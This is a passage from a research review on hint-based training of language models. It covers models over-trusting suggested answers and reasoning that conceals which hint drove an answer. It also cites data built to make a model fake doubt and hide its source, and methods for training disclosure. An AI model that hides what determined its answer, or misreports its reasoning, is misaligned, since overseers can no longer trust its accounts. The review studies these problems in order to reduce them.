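With a shift of 2, an answer that the model chose 10% of the time rises to 45%, and one it chose 80% of the time rises to 97%. The average shift was roughly the same whatever the answer's initial probability, at least between 10% and 90%, but the shift varied a good deal from question to question. The dog's suggestions produced average shifts of 2.40 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 2.08 in Gemma 4 E2B, and the professor's produced 3.86 and 3.42.

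Guo and colleagues also told the models how accurate the source was. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random, Bayes' rule gives a shift of ln(3r/(1 − r)). A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its suggestion should have no effect.

| Stated accuracy | Shift under Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
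| 0% | Rule the answer out | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |

Qwen adjusted its answers by almost exactly the right amount for a source with 95% accuracy, but it barely discounted the bad sources. Even when the source was described as guessing, the average probability of the suggested answer rose from 49% to 85%. The models could move away from an answer when the professor thought the answer was "not (X)", so they weren't just picking whichever letter appeared in the prompt.

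Even a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" produced a small positive shift of about 0.44 in both models. In another test, the suggestions appeared in a passage supposedly retrieved from a website. A warning not to rely on the passage reduced the shifts by one to two units but left them well above zero.

These models hadn't trained on hindsight hints as far as the study is concerned, so the results show a tendency that hint training might strengthen. To explore how rewards could produce it, Guo and colleagues considered training that gives a reward R for choosing the suggested answer, with a KL penalty of weight β for moving away from the base model. The best policy under this objective is

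$$\pi^*(j\mid x,h)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(j\mid x,h)\cdot\begin{cases}e^{R/\beta} & \text{if } j \text{ is the suggested answer}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

It adds R/β to the log-odds of the suggested answer. With the values used, R = 1 and β = 0.6, this adds 1.67, which would raise a probability of 10% to 37%.

This compares the model before and after training on the same hinted prompt, whereas the tests above compared hinted and plain prompts for one model. Guo and colleagues connect the two with a simple identity:

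$$\Delta = A + B - C$$

After training, the hint shifts the answer's log-odds by A + B − C, where A is the shift before training, B is how much training raised the log-odds on the hinted prompt, and C is how much it raised them on the plain prompt. If the hint had no effect at first, and training adds 1.67 with the hint and 0.5 without it, the final shift is 1.17. So even if the model responds only modestly to hints, training may have changed its unaided answers.

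One experiment tested this in a small transformer trained on 800 artificial questions. The model first learned that one source carried no information and that another was right about 47.5% of the time. Training then rewarded it equally for following either source. After 5,000 updates, it followed the useless source substantially more than before, and the informative one even more. Its answers to plain prompts also changed, even though this second stage included none. This happened because the model uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt.

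Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment shows that rewards can produce such a pattern, not that they did so in Qwen or Gemma. They also chose which checkpoint to analyze partly because its response curves looked like those of the real models. They rewarded the suggested answer whether or not it was correct, whereas hinted reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers. But if the hint is always the correct answer, the two rewards are identical on hinted prompts. An abstract cue is less likely to produce this pattern because it doesn't suggest a particular answer.

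*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it used reinforcement learning with hints. Its method, RGPO, gives worked reasoning as a hint only after unaided attempts fail, then trains the model to produce the successful responses from the plain prompt. The paper compared this with a version that gave full hints throughout. With correct reasoning in the prompt, RGPO scored 93.8 and the full-hint version scored 95.2. With shuffled reasoning, which the model was free to ignore, RGPO scored 25.5, which was better than the full-hint version but well below the 38.4 it scored on plain prompts.

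Limiting hints to failures therefore seems to reduce the harm from bad hints without preventing it. Some of that 13-point drop may not come from hint training, since a long passage of muddled reasoning could distract any model. Another obvious remedy is to mix some false hints into training, so that the model is not always rewarded for following the hint.

### Concealing the hint

A verifier that checks only the answer gives a rollout the same reward whether or not it mentions using a hint. Researchers often have a reason to favor rollouts that don't mention the hint, because a phrase such as "according to the hint" makes no sense when the prompt contains no hint. But selecting these rollouts could teach the model to leave out what determined its answer.

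Suppose all eight hinted rollouts are correct, four of them mention the hint, and each mention costs 0.1. The rewards are 1 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05. GRPO gives the silent rollouts an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Without the deduction, the group would have produced no update. With it, the only difference the update acts on is whether the model mentioned the hint. (When Penaloza and colleagues tried a deduction of this size, it had only a slight effect.)

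To prepare data for fine-tuning, *SkillFactory* (2025) put the correct answer in the prompt for questions that were too hard and told the model never to mention it. It suggested that the model write "this does not feel right... maybe I should try again" and then reason toward the hinted answer. The program also discarded any response containing the word "hint". A model trained on such text could learn to express unfounded doubts and hide its sources.

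However, reasoning that doesn't mention a hint isn't always misleading. If the hint is to add 144, and the model then factors the equation and counts the divisors correctly, a reader can check every step without knowing where the idea came from. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The problem is more serious when the stated reasons don't support the answer, as with the three extra divisors in the earlier example.

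According to Guo and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* included experiments that trained models to choose wrong answers suggested by hints and checked whether the models disclosed this in their reasoning. They cite the paper among several studies that found that hints can change a model's answer without the model mentioning them in its reasoning. The training experiments are closer to hinted reinforcement learning than most of the evidence, though they rewarded models for following hints that pointed to wrong answers.

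Other results suggest that disclosure depends on the hint and the model. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models often used simple hints without saying so, but acknowledged correct hints written as equations more than 80% of the time on two sets of mathematics problems. They also often acknowledged wrong equations, but their accuracy still fell. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, although it tested only one type of hint.

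Researchers have had some success training models to be more open about what influences their answers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave a model questions with added cues, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. A second model read its reasoning and predicted what the first model would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence. Hase and Potts then trained the first model to produce the rewritten version and avoid the original.

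The second model's score was the geometric mean of two rates: how often it recognized that a cue had changed the answer, and how often it recognized that one hadn't. For instance, rates of 60% and 90% give a score of 73%. Training raised the score by about 35 points, much more than prompts asking for faithful reasoning did. The improvement didn't extend to cues that argued against an answer. Training improved predictions by only two points on more general changes to the question.

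The method makes a model disclose that it used a cue but doesn't make it rely on the cue any less. It also conflicts with the usual aim of hint training, which is to produce reasoning that reads naturally without the hint. Training for disclosure separately, on prompts where the cue could also appear in real use, might avoid this conflict.

Another approach is to leave the reasoning alone and ask the model about the hint afterwards. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say whether and how its answer would change if a suggestion were removed. They based the correct explanations on the model's behavior before this training, and added a penalty to keep that behavior from changing much. On the questions where it still changed, 79% of the explanations that matched either the old or the new behavior matched the new. The model had therefore learned to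 describe its current behavior, although it was trained only on explanations of its earlier behavior. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the earlier behavior better.

This could be useful during hint training, when a model's response to hints keeps changing. The result also held for other tasks, including judging whether a person had behaved badly. But varying the learning rate produced some evidence that keeping behavior stable is not enough by itself.

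*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) used more varied training data. An AI agent looked for odd behavior in responses to real prompts, edited the prompts, and measured whether the behavior changed. In one case, Gemma misread a function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed them. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict the results of such edits. Both became substantially better at judging whether removing a hint would change their answer, although the training didn't target planted hints.

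The models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts as an outside observer. In a separate test, a model trained on another model's behavior predicted it as well as that model could predict itself. So the training may teach a model what kinds of text tend to influence models like it, without giving it any special insight into its own workings. That knowledge is still useful for detecting a hint's influence. Neither study tested models that had learned to conceal hindsight hints.

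### When behavior stays with the prompt

A method called inoculation prompting uses a model's tendency to tie behavior to its prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, a model trained this way learns both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal lettering.

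They attribute this to the instruction, which makes the Spanish text unsurprising, so training on it does little to change the model's general behavior. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish first word from 0.01 to 0.95. An update raises that word's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, so this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

A hint could weaken the skill it is meant to teach in the same way. For example, the hinted update barely reinforced the token "144" because the hint had already made it likely. Tan and colleagues also found that the effect can spread to a trait the prompt doesn't mention. In GPT-4.1, the instruction to speak Spanish made the model worse at learning to write in capital letters, but this didn't happen in Qwen2.5-7B.

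But the analogy is loose. GPT-4.1 could already write Spanish on request, and the same sentence accounted for the Spanish in every training example. Hints differ from problem to problem, and a good hint leaves work that the model often gets wrong, so it still has plenty to learn. Tan and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning on prepared text, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses and learns from its failures too. Setlur and colleagues trained a model entirely on hinted prompts, and it still improved on prompts without hints.

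Other experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest that what the prompt describes matters. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it express harmful views on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the harmful views, but the model still wrote insecure code without the instruction. A similar prompt that didn't describe the bad behavior didn't help. By analogy, a skill that the hint doesn't supply should be more likely to persist when the hint is removed.

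The countermeasures tested in hinted reinforcement learning all give the model practice without the hint by mixing in plain prompts, fading the hints, or training on successful responses with the hint removed. When RGPO used the third method, it scored 4.8 points higher on plain prompts than the version that always had full hints.

The same tendency might limit the other side effects, since a model that reasons backwards only when it has a hint does no harm by it once the hint is gone. Penaloza and colleagues saw something similar when their model talked about its secret hints more and more on hinted prompts but not on plain ones. Stating in the hinted prompt that working backwards is acceptable there could encourage this separation, but it would probably contain the habit without removing it. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring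 back the harmful views in a model that had been trained with a different instruction.

Hints placed in the response itself can't be contained this way. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) trained models on recorded reasoning with hints inserted. The models then began writing hints to themselves, in 23.7% of test responses after training on the data with the fewest hints and 30.6% after training on data with more. A model trained on reasoning without hints never did this in 1,440 responses. The models gave the tokens in these passages an average probability of about 94%, which suggests that they had partly memorized the tutor's phrases. Responses were also more repetitive when the training data had more hints. Removing the training examples that had many hints and made no progress helped the models finish their responses.
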